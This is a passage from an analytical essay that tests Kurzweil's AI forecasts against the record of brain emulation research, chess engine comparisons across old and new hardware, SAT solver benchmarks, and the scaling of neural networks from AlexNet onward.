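Kurzweil's best-known critics mostly accepted his forecast for computing power, at least for the sake of argument, but doubted that anyone would know what software to run on the machines. His main answer was always that researchers would learn the software of intelligence from the brain. The record of brain modelling since then tests both the objection and his answer.

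### Searle's question and Lanier's laptop

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999 and asked why more computing power should generate more intelligence. Searle took Kurzweil to believe that intelligence is a matter of finding the right formulas and applying them repeatedly. He conceded that Kurzweil does not think brute force is enough, because somebody still has to find the formulas. Kurzweil expected that to take a few more decades, reasoning that evolution had done it in a few billion years and people had made a good start in a few thousand. Chip prices do little to support this guess about the pace of research.

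Searle assumed that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted and spent most of his review on consciousness. He argued that a program that shuffles symbols doesn't produce a conscious mind, just as a computer model of a stomach doesn't digest a pizza. This argument doesn't count against human-level AI, because a machine could do the full range of human intellectual work without being conscious by Searle's standard. He closed with a more relevant point, writing that anyone who wants to build a conscious machine should first find out how the brain produces consciousness, and that on this question "Moore's Law provides no answers".

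In a letter to The New York Review of Books the next month, Kurzweil complained that Searle had overlooked his main thesis, that people were learning how to organise computing power by reverse engineering the brain. Searle replied that the book said almost nothing about how the brain works and focused instead on the advantages of better hardware.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made a more practical complaint in *One Half a Manifesto*, a 2000 essay on the website Edge. He saw "a reverse Moore's Law" in software, which grew slower and more bloated as processors improved. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files for searching, but his new one had to run overnight even though it was far faster.

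Lanier's first reason was that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read it. Large programs also accumulate old code, and programmers spend their time patching the places where it doesn't fit. For many algorithms, the work grows faster than the data. With insertion sort, for example, a list twice as long takes four times the work, so a machine twice as fast can sort a list only about 1.4 times as long in the same time. Lanier wrote on Edge that he saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without new and unforeseen intellectual achievements.

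In his reply on Edge, Kurzweil invited Lanier to try to do real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He said programs respond slowly because users keep asking them to do more. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought speech recognition software that had a 1,000-word vocabulary, could not follow continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By the time of his reply, $50 bought a program that had a 100,000-word vocabulary and could follow continuous speech after five minutes of training. He estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year.

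Those two doubling times support much of Lanier's point. Over a decade, programmers would become about three times as productive while the hardware became a thousand times as powerful. Productivity also measures how quickly people write programs they already know how to write. The speech example is better evidence, since the program did things its predecessor couldn't. But part of the gain came from faster chips and larger memories, and Kurzweil didn't separate that part from the gain due to better software.

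Kurzweil was more persuasive about programs that learn. In his own field, pattern recognition, engineers used neural networks and other methods that organise themselves from data. He argued that such programs can become more complex without becoming brittle the way hand-written code does. Lanier had doubted that a neural network running on Linux would get far, even if it grew huge with Moore's law, because in every example he knew, the part of a system that changes quickly can't change very much. Germs, for example, adapt to a new drug within years but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Lanier was wrong about how much such networks could learn. Developers now train enormous ones, mostly on Linux machines, and the same training program can produce very different skills from different data.

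### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They argued that Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires software to advance as well as hardware, and that running existing software faster is not enough. They wrote that better software needs "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", according to extracts in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011).

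AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes three ways people could get the software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045. They argued that scientific understanding was growing too slowly, and that duplicating a brain would require a good account of how its parts behave, which nobody had. AI research seemed to them far from producing an equivalent, and they saw no sign of exponential improvement in it.

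They expected slow progress because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need increasingly specialised knowledge and have to keep expanding their theories, as an extract in *Existential risk from AI* explains. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example from neuroscience, where closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

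The brake's effect on Kurzweil's forecast depends on how quickly research tools improve and how quickly the work needed for each new step in understanding grows. Suppose the tools become twice as good each year, but each step takes twice as much work as the last. Scientists then advance one step a year, so exponential growth in the tools produces only steady progress. If the work per step rises more slowly than the tools improve, progress accelerates, as Kurzweil expected. Allen and Greaves didn't measure either rate. AI Impacts made much the same criticism, that purely qualitative claims about slow progress cannot show that science will miss a particular date.

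Kurzweil replied within days. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which he said he had written partly to answer the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". He compared his law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably. He argued that individual research projects are similarly unpredictable, while the overall trend is not. A century of data supported this for price-performance, but there is no comparable trend to extend for understanding of the brain, because nobody has an agreed unit for measuring it.

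He also cited a measured gain in algorithms, reported in 2010 by President Obama's science advisers. In 1988, a certain production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. By 2003 it took about a minute, 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000, which means the algorithms' speed doubled roughly every year. This is a good answer to Lanier's claim that software always lags, but a weaker one to Allen and Greaves, because linear programming already had a correct method in 1988 and researchers only had to speed it up.

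### How much design a brain contains

Kurzweil took Allen to be saying that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. His most original reply was that this is impossible, because a brain can't contain more design information than the genome that specifies it.

Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of the targets of 100 trillion connections would fill about 460 trillion bytes. The human genome comes to about 800 million bytes. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes a passage in which Kurzweil put it at about 50 million after compression. The list of connections is about nine million times as long as the compressed genome, so most of the brain's wiring must come from patterns that repeat many times, as Kurzweil said, or from chance and experience.

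This is a sound argument against the idea that evolution designed each circuit separately, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to work out. A genome works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry accounts for much of what happens, and a short set of instructions can have results that are very hard to trace back to those instructions. Kurzweil accepted part of this. Skepticblog reports that he and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agreed that nobody can reverse engineer the brain from the genome and that researchers have to examine the brain itself.

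The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that the size of a genome is a poor guide to how hard a nervous system is to understand. Its genome has about 100 million letters, or 25 million bytes before compression, which is half of Kurzweil's compressed figure for humans. Biologists have had nearly the whole sequence since 1998, but they still can't fully explain how the worm's 302 neurons work together.

### A worm that needs almost no computing power

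Kurzweil wanted scientists to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and then to reuse the brain's methods in AI. He told Allen that he didn't propose to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. Cannon (2011) went further in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already objected that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies.

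The worm *C. elegans* is a good test of this dispute because the computing power has been available for as long as its wiring diagram. John White and colleagues published the diagram in 1986, having traced the wiring through electron microscope images of very thin slices. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) explains that this map still had a large gap among the neurons of the ventral nerve cord, and presents a more complete version. *Functional Connectomics from Data* (2017) works with 6,393 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 890 gap junctions, which pass electric current directly.

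*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s. At the upper figure, simulating the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* would take about 1.2 billion FLOP/s, which is less than the 1.9 billion peak speed of the Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985. A $1,000 graphics card from 2025 could simulate about 46,000 of these worms at once. Even if each worm neuron needed a thousand times as much arithmetic as a mouse neuron, the card would be more than fast enough to simulate one worm.

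Forty years after White's map, there are computer models of the worm that move a simulated body and reproduce particular behaviours, but none is a working copy of the animal's nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models of several species on ten dimensions, including cell types, learning and chemical signalling, and found none that did well on all of them. The work on the worm comes close to refuting the strong claim as it applies to copying a brain, because researchers had ample computing power for decades but lacked knowledge of how the cells behave.

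The equations that modellers use show what is missing. In a standard model of the kind that *Functional Connectomics from Data* describes, the voltage V of each neuron changes according to

C dV/dt = −G(V − E) − I_gap − I_syn + I_input

C is the cell's capacitance, which sets how much charge it takes to change the voltage. G and E describe how current leaks through the cell's membrane. The other terms are the currents from gap junctions, chemical synapses and outside sources. The wiring diagram shows which neurons contribute to I_gap and I_syn. Other experiments have to supply the values of C, G and E, the strength of each synapse, and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.

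If each of the worm's 302 neurons could either excite or inhibit all its targets, 2³⁰² different models, or about 10⁹¹, would fit the same wiring diagram, even before anyone chose the strengths of the connections. Other experiments have settled many of these choices. A faster computer can try more of the remaining models, but finding the right one still requires measurements of the living animal to compare them with.

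Such measurements are scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain individually and at the same time. The best figure for the worm is about half. Recording neurons is often not enough, because different models can predict the same activity, so researchers also need to switch individual cells on and off and see what changes. Many signals do not travel along the wires. Chemicals called neuromodulators and neuropeptides spread through the tissue and change how whole groups of neurons respond. Electron microscopes reveal little about them, and most models leave them out. A wiring diagram also shows the synapses at only one moment, and they keep changing as an animal learns.

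Progress may also have been slow because few people tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. With more people and money, researchers might have emulated the worm sooner. That would weaken the case for a complexity brake, but it would not support the strong claim, because the faster progress would have come from more research rather than more computing power.

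### From the fly to the human brain

The Human Brain Project was well funded. It ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, about two thirds of it from the European Union. Its first leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that he could build a detailed model of the human brain within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of it in 2015, and it turned more towards atlases, data and shared computing tools. That year he and colleagues published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from the cortex of a young rat, roughly a three-millionth of the number in a human brain. Tangermann writes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the Human Brain Project "fell largely flat". That is a fair verdict on the original promise,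 but the atlases and tools remain in use.

The project's failure counts more against Markram's method than against Kurzweil's, since Markram was building from the bottom up and Kurzweil said he wanted to understand the parts first. But Kurzweil's version has also made slow progress. In his reply to Lanier, around 2001, he called it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. His best example was the work of the engineer Lloyd Watts. Kurzweil told Edge that Watts had modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound, and had used the result to help a speech recogniser pick out one speaker against background noise. Watts's company later sold noise-reducing chips for mobile phones. The method succeeded here, but only for one sense, with unusually well-studied circuits. About five years before Kurzweil's deadline, comprehensive models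 of mammal brains are still at what Zanichelli and colleagues call the proof-of-concept stage.

Brain modellers have done best with the fruit fly. In 2024 a large consortium published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and, as Tangermann reports, 54.5 million synapses. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the brain emulation report, led one simulation of the whole network. Every neuron in it followed the same simple rule of adding up its inputs and firing above a threshold. His team set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses and used the likely transmitter to decide whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. When they switched on the sugar-sensing taste neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. It did similarly well for grooming.

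This is more than the bird comparison would suggest. A wiring diagram with a few crude assumptions was enough to trace some circuits from the senses to the muscles, but not to reproduce a whole fly. The model does not learn and has almost no body chemistry, and the researchers tested it on a few reflex-like behaviours. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites a 2026 article in *The Verge* headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer".

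For larger brains, simulations include far more neurons than anyone has mapped. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Fugaku supercomputer, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The simulation had about 80 times as many, and its builders had to derive the wiring from databases of cell types and connections between regions.

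The gap is wider for the human brain. A group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany showed that JUPITER, then the world's fourth most powerful supercomputer, could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cerebral cortex. The only human tissue mapped in similar detail to the fly is about a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, whom Tangermann quotes, said that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain".

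Hardware still imposes limits, mainly of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single advanced chip can provide, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, while the largest such chip holds 288 gigabytes. Several chips together have enough memory, but they have to exchange signals quickly. More money can reduce these engineering problems. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which also concludes that measurement is a greater obstacle than computing power to copying a particular living person's brain.

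Kurzweil expected annual doubling in brain scanning. The closest long-run data for checking this cover recordings of individual neurons, mostly in animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data such recordings can capture per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. Annual doubling would have produced about a 130,000-fold increase. The cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish, halving roughly every five years. Both trends are evidence against the idea that brain research had stalled, but both are much slower than Kurzweil's forecast required.

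The costs may now fall faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that a wiring diagram of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates about five years and $100 million, partly because an AI program can do much of the tracing and checking. That would be less than $1.50 a neuron, but at the same rate a human brain would still cost about $120 billion. The essay predicts the first human brain emulation within the next few decades, long after Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI.

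### Capable AI without a science of cognition

Brain science was supposed to supply AI with its methods, but by the 2020s AI was mostly helping brain science instead. Researchers who map brains use AI programs to trace neurons. In November 2026 Stanford announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about whether the project is feasible or useful.

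The detailed brain scans that Kurzweil was counting on played little part in the neural networks that developers scaled up into today's language models. AI did borrow from neuroscience, but loosely and from old, fairly coarse findings. The idea of a network of simple connected units goes back to a 1943 model of the neuron, and studies of the visual cortex in the 1950s and 1960s inspired some later designs for recognising images.

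Allen and Greaves were therefore right that Kurzweil's preferred route would be slow, but wrong that AI could not get far without it. They had written that nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Engineers have since built systems that converse, write programs and solve hard mathematical problems, even though no such understanding exists. Of the ways to get the software that AI Impacts describes, building an equivalent from scratch has worked best so far. Allen and Greaves's forecast for 2045 could still turn out to be correct, since they were writing about machines that surpass people altogether.

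Their mistake was to assume that building something requires understanding the natural version of it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues against this assumption using the history of flight, in which the complexity of birds was a poor guide to how long aircraft would take to develop. The Wright brothers needed to know a good deal about wings and propellers, which they tested in a wind tunnel, but they did not need to know how a bird's muscles and feathers work together. Similarly, AI developers needed methods for training large networks, which took decades of research, but they did not need to explain how the brain works.

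Language models learn from written text, which is far easier to collect than recordings of neurons. This helps explain why imitation from text advanced so much faster than copying the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, and an emulation as one that also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If someone asked it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. This example is a reason to doubt that imitation can reach the full range of human intellectual work, though a model trained on the writing of millions of people has much more to learn from than one diary.

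Brain emulation also bears on whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly. Supercomputers can already run simplified networks the size of a human cortex, so this route has a hardware overhang, and a scientist who discovered how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure could apply the discovery on existing machines. Allen and Greaves expected science to advance through such "unpredictable flashes of insight". But the discovery would not produce a human mind within months, because somebody would still have to scan a brain, and scanning even a mouse brain would take about five years on the optimistic estimate. The inventors of a better learning algorithm, by contrast, can try it on existing data the same week.

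## Chess: old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones

Chess programs from the 1990s still exist, so programmers can run one on a modern machine, or limit a modern program to the speed of an old computer. Comparing the results helps separate the contribution of faster machines from that of better programs. Brain modellers cannot run this kind of experiment.

### Ratings and search trees

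Chess players measure strength by the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. For a player rated d points above an opponent, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a chess player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, counting a draw as half a win. The expected score rises to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 points and a professional at about 2,200. The highest human rating is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

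A traditional chess program searches a tree of possible moves and replies, and scores the positions at the ends of the branches. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that tried them all would need 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work by skipping the remaining replies to a move once the program finds one that refutes it. At best, each further move then multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites a 1991 estimate of about the same factor.

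In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other, varying only how many levels they searched. Each extra level added about 200 Elo points up to a rating of 2,000, and less above that. When each extra level takes six times the work, 200 points per level is about 77 points for each doubling of speed. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces roughly steady growth in rating, at least for a while.

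IBM's Deep Blue relied on this relationship. Coding Horror's *Chess* lists the speeds of the machine and its predecessors, which rose from 50,000 positions a second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997, doubling every year. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes the team's planning estimate of 200 points for each tenfold gain in speed. On that estimate, twelve years of faster hardware were worth about 720 points. AI Impacts points out that winning a short match against Kasparov does not prove that Deep Blue deserved a higher rating than his. Programs on ordinary computers passed the best human rating in 2006.

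### A modern program at 1990s speed

Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hippke (2020) asked how much of this hardware a better program would have needed. He had Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016 without a neural network, play 10,000 games against copies of itself that could examine fewer positions, and against older programs whose ratings served as reference points. He then used old benchmarks to work out which processors could have examined that many positions in tournament time.

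Stockfish's rating fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850 points, at 68 MIPS (million instructions per second). Intel's 486 processor at 100 MHz, which went into desktop computers in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, a home computer running Stockfish could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeated the work more carefully and moved the date to 1997. This time he looked up how fast old computers had run Stockfish instead of converting from MIPS. Programs of the period reached Kasparov's level on home computers only around 2006, so the better software was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or at least a hundredfold increase in computing power. The exact year is uncertain because, as Hippke acknowledged, the pre-2000 speeds could be off by a factor of a few, and his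 figures would also fit an earlier date. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second. In the 22.5 seconds he assumed for each move, it would examine about 140,000 positions, which his tests put at roughly 2,980 points.

*Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a separate series of more than 110,000 games, found that Stockfish needs to examine fewer than 100,000 positions per move to match a top human player. Deep Blue examined 200 million per second. Stockfish needs far fewer because it is much better at choosing which lines to follow and judging the positions it reaches.

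These results undermine Moravec's use of Deep Blue to check his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. If 68 MIPS is enough to play at Kasparov's level, and chess took a thirtieth of Kasparov's brainpower, as Moravec supposed, the whole brain comes to only about 2,000 MIPS. Even if Hippke's figure is ten times too low, Moravec's check is still off by a factor of thousands. The first machine to do a job can use far more computing power than the job requires, so its power is poor evidence of how much is needed.

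### A 1990s program on a modern machine

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, also ran an old program on a new machine. He wanted to use Fritz, a leading program of 1997, but could not connect such an old version to modern testing software. He instead used Rebel 6.0, from a line of programs that had won a world computer championship in 1992. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against a 2021 version of Stockfish running on the same modern machine.

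The result shows that the gap was enormous but not how large it was. Rebel's rating on a 90 MHz Pentium was 1,129 points below the modern program's. With a difference that large, the Elo formula predicts about three draws in 1,000 games, so even a considerable improvement from the new machine could have gone unnoticed. Measuring that improvement would have taken many more games than Hippke had time to play.

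He got a clearer answer by comparing a 2013 version of Stockfish with one from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the newer one. Over those eight years, the best processor for under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving the 2013 version that eightfold increase closed between 30% and 50% of the rating gap, depending on whether he measured the gap from games between versions of Stockfish or from a rating list that includes other programs. He attributed the remaining 50% to 70% to better algorithms. The games were all very fast, and slower ones might give a different split.

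The AI researcher Paul Christiano had prompted this work by offering prizes of up to $10,000 for it. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he divided progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers in 1995 had no reason to design for machines a thousand times faster, so running their program on one puts it at a disadvantage. Running a modern program on a 1995 machine puts the modern program at a disadvantage, because few people still try to make programs play well at such low speeds.

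Christiano later used Hippke's measurements to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which had won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern software would have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power Fritz used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over 1,000. By this measure, hardware contributed several times as much as software. But software matters far more for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old program basically cannot reach it on any machine, however fast.

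How much of the progress in computer chess was due to hardware depends on the standard of play chosen for the comparison, because a better search method saves more work the deeper it searches. If an old program does six times as much work for each extra level of search and a new one does only three times as much, the new program needs a sixteenth of the work at four levels and about a four-thousandth at twelve. The improvement therefore looks modest at the depth a slow machine can reach and enormous at modern depths.

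### The range in which more computing power helps

Kai Laskos, who tests chess software, measured the effect of doubling directly in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. He made the program Houdini 3 play against itself, allowing one side to examine twice as many positions per move. He played 5,000 games at each of the fastest settings and 1,000 at the slowest, where the last match took three days. The table compares some of his results with Hippke's for Stockfish 8 and with those from Laskos's later test of Critter 1.6. Each entry is the number of Elo points a program gained by doubling its search to roughly the size in the first column.

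| Positions per move after doubling | Critter 1.6 | Houdini 3 | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 108 | | |
| 800 | 188 | | |
| 1,600 | 404 | | |
| 4,000 | 356 | 303 | |
| 8,000 | 302 | 280 | 335 |
| 16,000 | 272 | 237 | 201 |
| 64,000 | 201 | 179 | 86 |
| 250,000 | | 136 | 53 |
| 1 million | | 115 | 108 |
| 4 million | | 79 | 28 |
| 16 million | | 68 | 14 |

Houdini's gain from a doubling of speed falls from 237 points at 16,000 positions to 79 at 4 million, so it takes more computing power to match a software improvement at the higher level. If a programmer made Houdini 200 points stronger, the old version could catch up with one doubling of speed at 16,000 positions. At 4 million it would need three doublings, or eight times the computing power.

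The Critter figures show that the gain from each doubling can rise before it falls. Blass (2018), in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, had noticed that Stockfish seemed to gain little from a doubling when it searched only a hundred or so positions. Laskos replied that Stockfish counts positions too coarsely for such a test, and repeated it with Critter, which counts them exactly. Critter gained 404 points from a later doubling but only 108 from its first, because a program that searches so few positions plays badly whether it examines 100 or 200.

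An algorithm therefore makes good use of extra computing power only within a certain range. It doesn't work properly below that range, and each doubling above it adds little. The range often starts higher for new methods. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a neural network, needed about twice the computing power of Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a slow processor, and that some old machines might be unable to run such a network. A programmer with a slow computer could reasonably reject a method that later turns out to be the best.

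A program's rating can flatten because of the game rather than the algorithm. Nobody can play better than perfectly, and two strong programs draw most of their games, so a rating must level off somewhere. But Laskos's results suggest that chess itself was not the limit. He extrapolated them to unlimited thinking time and put perfect play at about 4,800 points, over 1,600 above Houdini at an ordinary tournament speed, although this meant extending a curve far beyond the data.

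An old program with unlimited computing power would play perfectly, because chess is finite and the program could eventually search all of it. But there are more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a machine that examined 10¹⁸ a second would need about three billion billion years to cover them. The strong claim is therefore true of chess in principle, but it could not help anyone forecast when a program would reach a particular strength.

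### Other problems and other fields

Researchers have tested old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones more cleanly with logic problems than with chess. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to determine whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019, with 15 minutes per problem on a set of 200. The table gives the number solved.

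| | Grasp (1996) | zChaff (2001) | siege (2003) | Glucose (2016) | CaDiCaL (2019) | MapleSat (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 73 | 48 | 37 | 106 | 98 | 77 |
| 2019 computer | 76 | 71 | 93 | 188 | 190 | 195 |

The best old solver on the old computer solved 73 problems. A new computer alone raised the best score to 93, and new software alone raised it to 106. Together they raised it to 195. More than half of the total gain appeared only when hardware and software improved together. Christiano attributed this part to adaptation, and a simple split between hardware and software would leave it out.

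On hardware twenty years newer, Grasp solved only three more problems, while siege solved 93 instead of 37. Grasp seems to have already been near the limit of what it could solve. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Their test problems came mainly from 2009 and 2012 competitions, which probably favours the newer solvers.

Grace gathered evidence from six fields: Boolean satisfiability (SAT), board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning problems and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and she attributed about half of this to hardware, though the estimates were noisy. She warned that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly, and that progress on anything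 easy to measure may be faster than progress on what matters. Her figures stop in 2013, and AI Impacts notes that machine learning advanced faster afterwards.

Thompson and colleagues reached a much higher figure for hardware. They compared the performance of past systems with the computing power they used, and found that computing power could account for 88% of the variation in performance in chess, 49% in Go, 87% in protein-folding prediction, and 73% to 94% in weather forecasting, depending on how many days ahead the forecast was for. In each field, steady gains required exponential increases in computing power. A tenfold increase was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error in temperature forecasts.

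The 88% for chess does not mean that faster machines alone would have produced 88% of the progress. Programs and computers improved over the same decades, so a comparison over time attributes much of the improvement in software to hardware. Thompson and colleagues say their result includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power. They also measured computing power in chess by positions examined per second, which goes up when programmers write faster code. Tests that change one thing at a time, as Hippke's did, are better evidence of what hardware contributes alone.

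The figure for protein folding is weaker still. It is based on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers checked reported how much computing power the system used. Two of the five are versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's neural-network system, which used new methods as well as more computation. In Go, where the share was lowest, programs improved sharply after 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it.

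A commenter under Christiano's post added an example from Go. The neural-network program KataGo plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core, even when it looks at only one position per move. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters of computers. The commenter still credited hardware, arguing that the search methods were old and that people could now afford to train large networks. Somebody still had to work out how to train them, so this example fits the middle claim better than the strong one.

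### A game with fixed rules

Stockfish could have run on 1990s machines, but it would have been hard to develop on them, because its developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games. Going by the speeds Hippke collected, a batch of tests that takes an hour on a good 2021 desktop processor would have taken more than a year on a 75 MHz Pentium. A comparison that only runs the finished program on an old machine leaves out this computation. It leaves out even more if the program uses a trained neural network, because the training happens before the first move. Christiano wanted to exclude such aids, or at least measure them separately.

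Chess programs also improved gradually, taking about 49 years to get from beginner level in 1957 to passing the best human rating in 2006. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in the ratings equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress, and it came when a rating list moved to faster computers and a much stronger program appeared at about the same time. At the average rate of 37.6 points a year that Thompson and colleagues found, a program would take about 20 years to go from scoring 10% against a given champion to scoring 90%. Programmers improved their software in many small steps, so there was no sudden leap despite the hardware overhang that Hippke measured.

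Another commenter objected that people study chess precisely because its progress was so long and steady, which makes it a poor guide to problems where one discovery changes everything. The objection seems right. Chess also has exact rules, so a program can work out the consequences of any move without trying it in the world, and every game ends in an undisputed result. Very little intellectual work offers either. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess by searching ahead, though no computer could then finish a game that way. Programmers spent the following decades improving a method they already had, so the history of chess cannot show how long it takes to find a missing method.

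## The GPT models: one design with more and more computing power

Neural networks, like game-tree search, are an old method, and for decades most AI researchers doubted that they would accomplish much. In 2012 a network called AlexNet easily beat its rivals at recognising objects in photographs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵, or 45 million times as much. The strongest evidence for the importance of computing power is that networks learned to do more as developers enlarged them, often with little change in design.

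### AlexNet and the ideas of the 1980s

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, which sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, which allowed five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet's main ideas were decades old. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a layered network that detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Backpropagation, which adjusts each connection in a network according to how much it contributed to an error, became popular in 1986. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories combined the two approaches in LeNet, and banks used it to read handwritten digits on cheques. The 1998 version of LeNet had about 60,000 parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million.

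By 2012 researchers had the hardware and the data to train a network of that size. Nvidia had opened its graphics chips to general programming in 2007, and AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Fei-Fei Li had begun work on ImageNet in 2006, and people had since labelled more than 14 million pictures for it by hand. The ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million of them for training.

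Krizhevsky and colleagues also relied on techniques that LeNet lacked:

- Rectified linear units pass on a positive signal unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In a small test, a network with these units learned about six times as fast as one with the older kind.
- Dropout switches off half the units in certain layers at random during each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training pictures.
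- Local normalisation damps a unit's signal when its neighbours respond strongly. It cut the error by about one percentage point, and later designers dropped it.
- Shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the pictures gave the network more varied examples to learn from.

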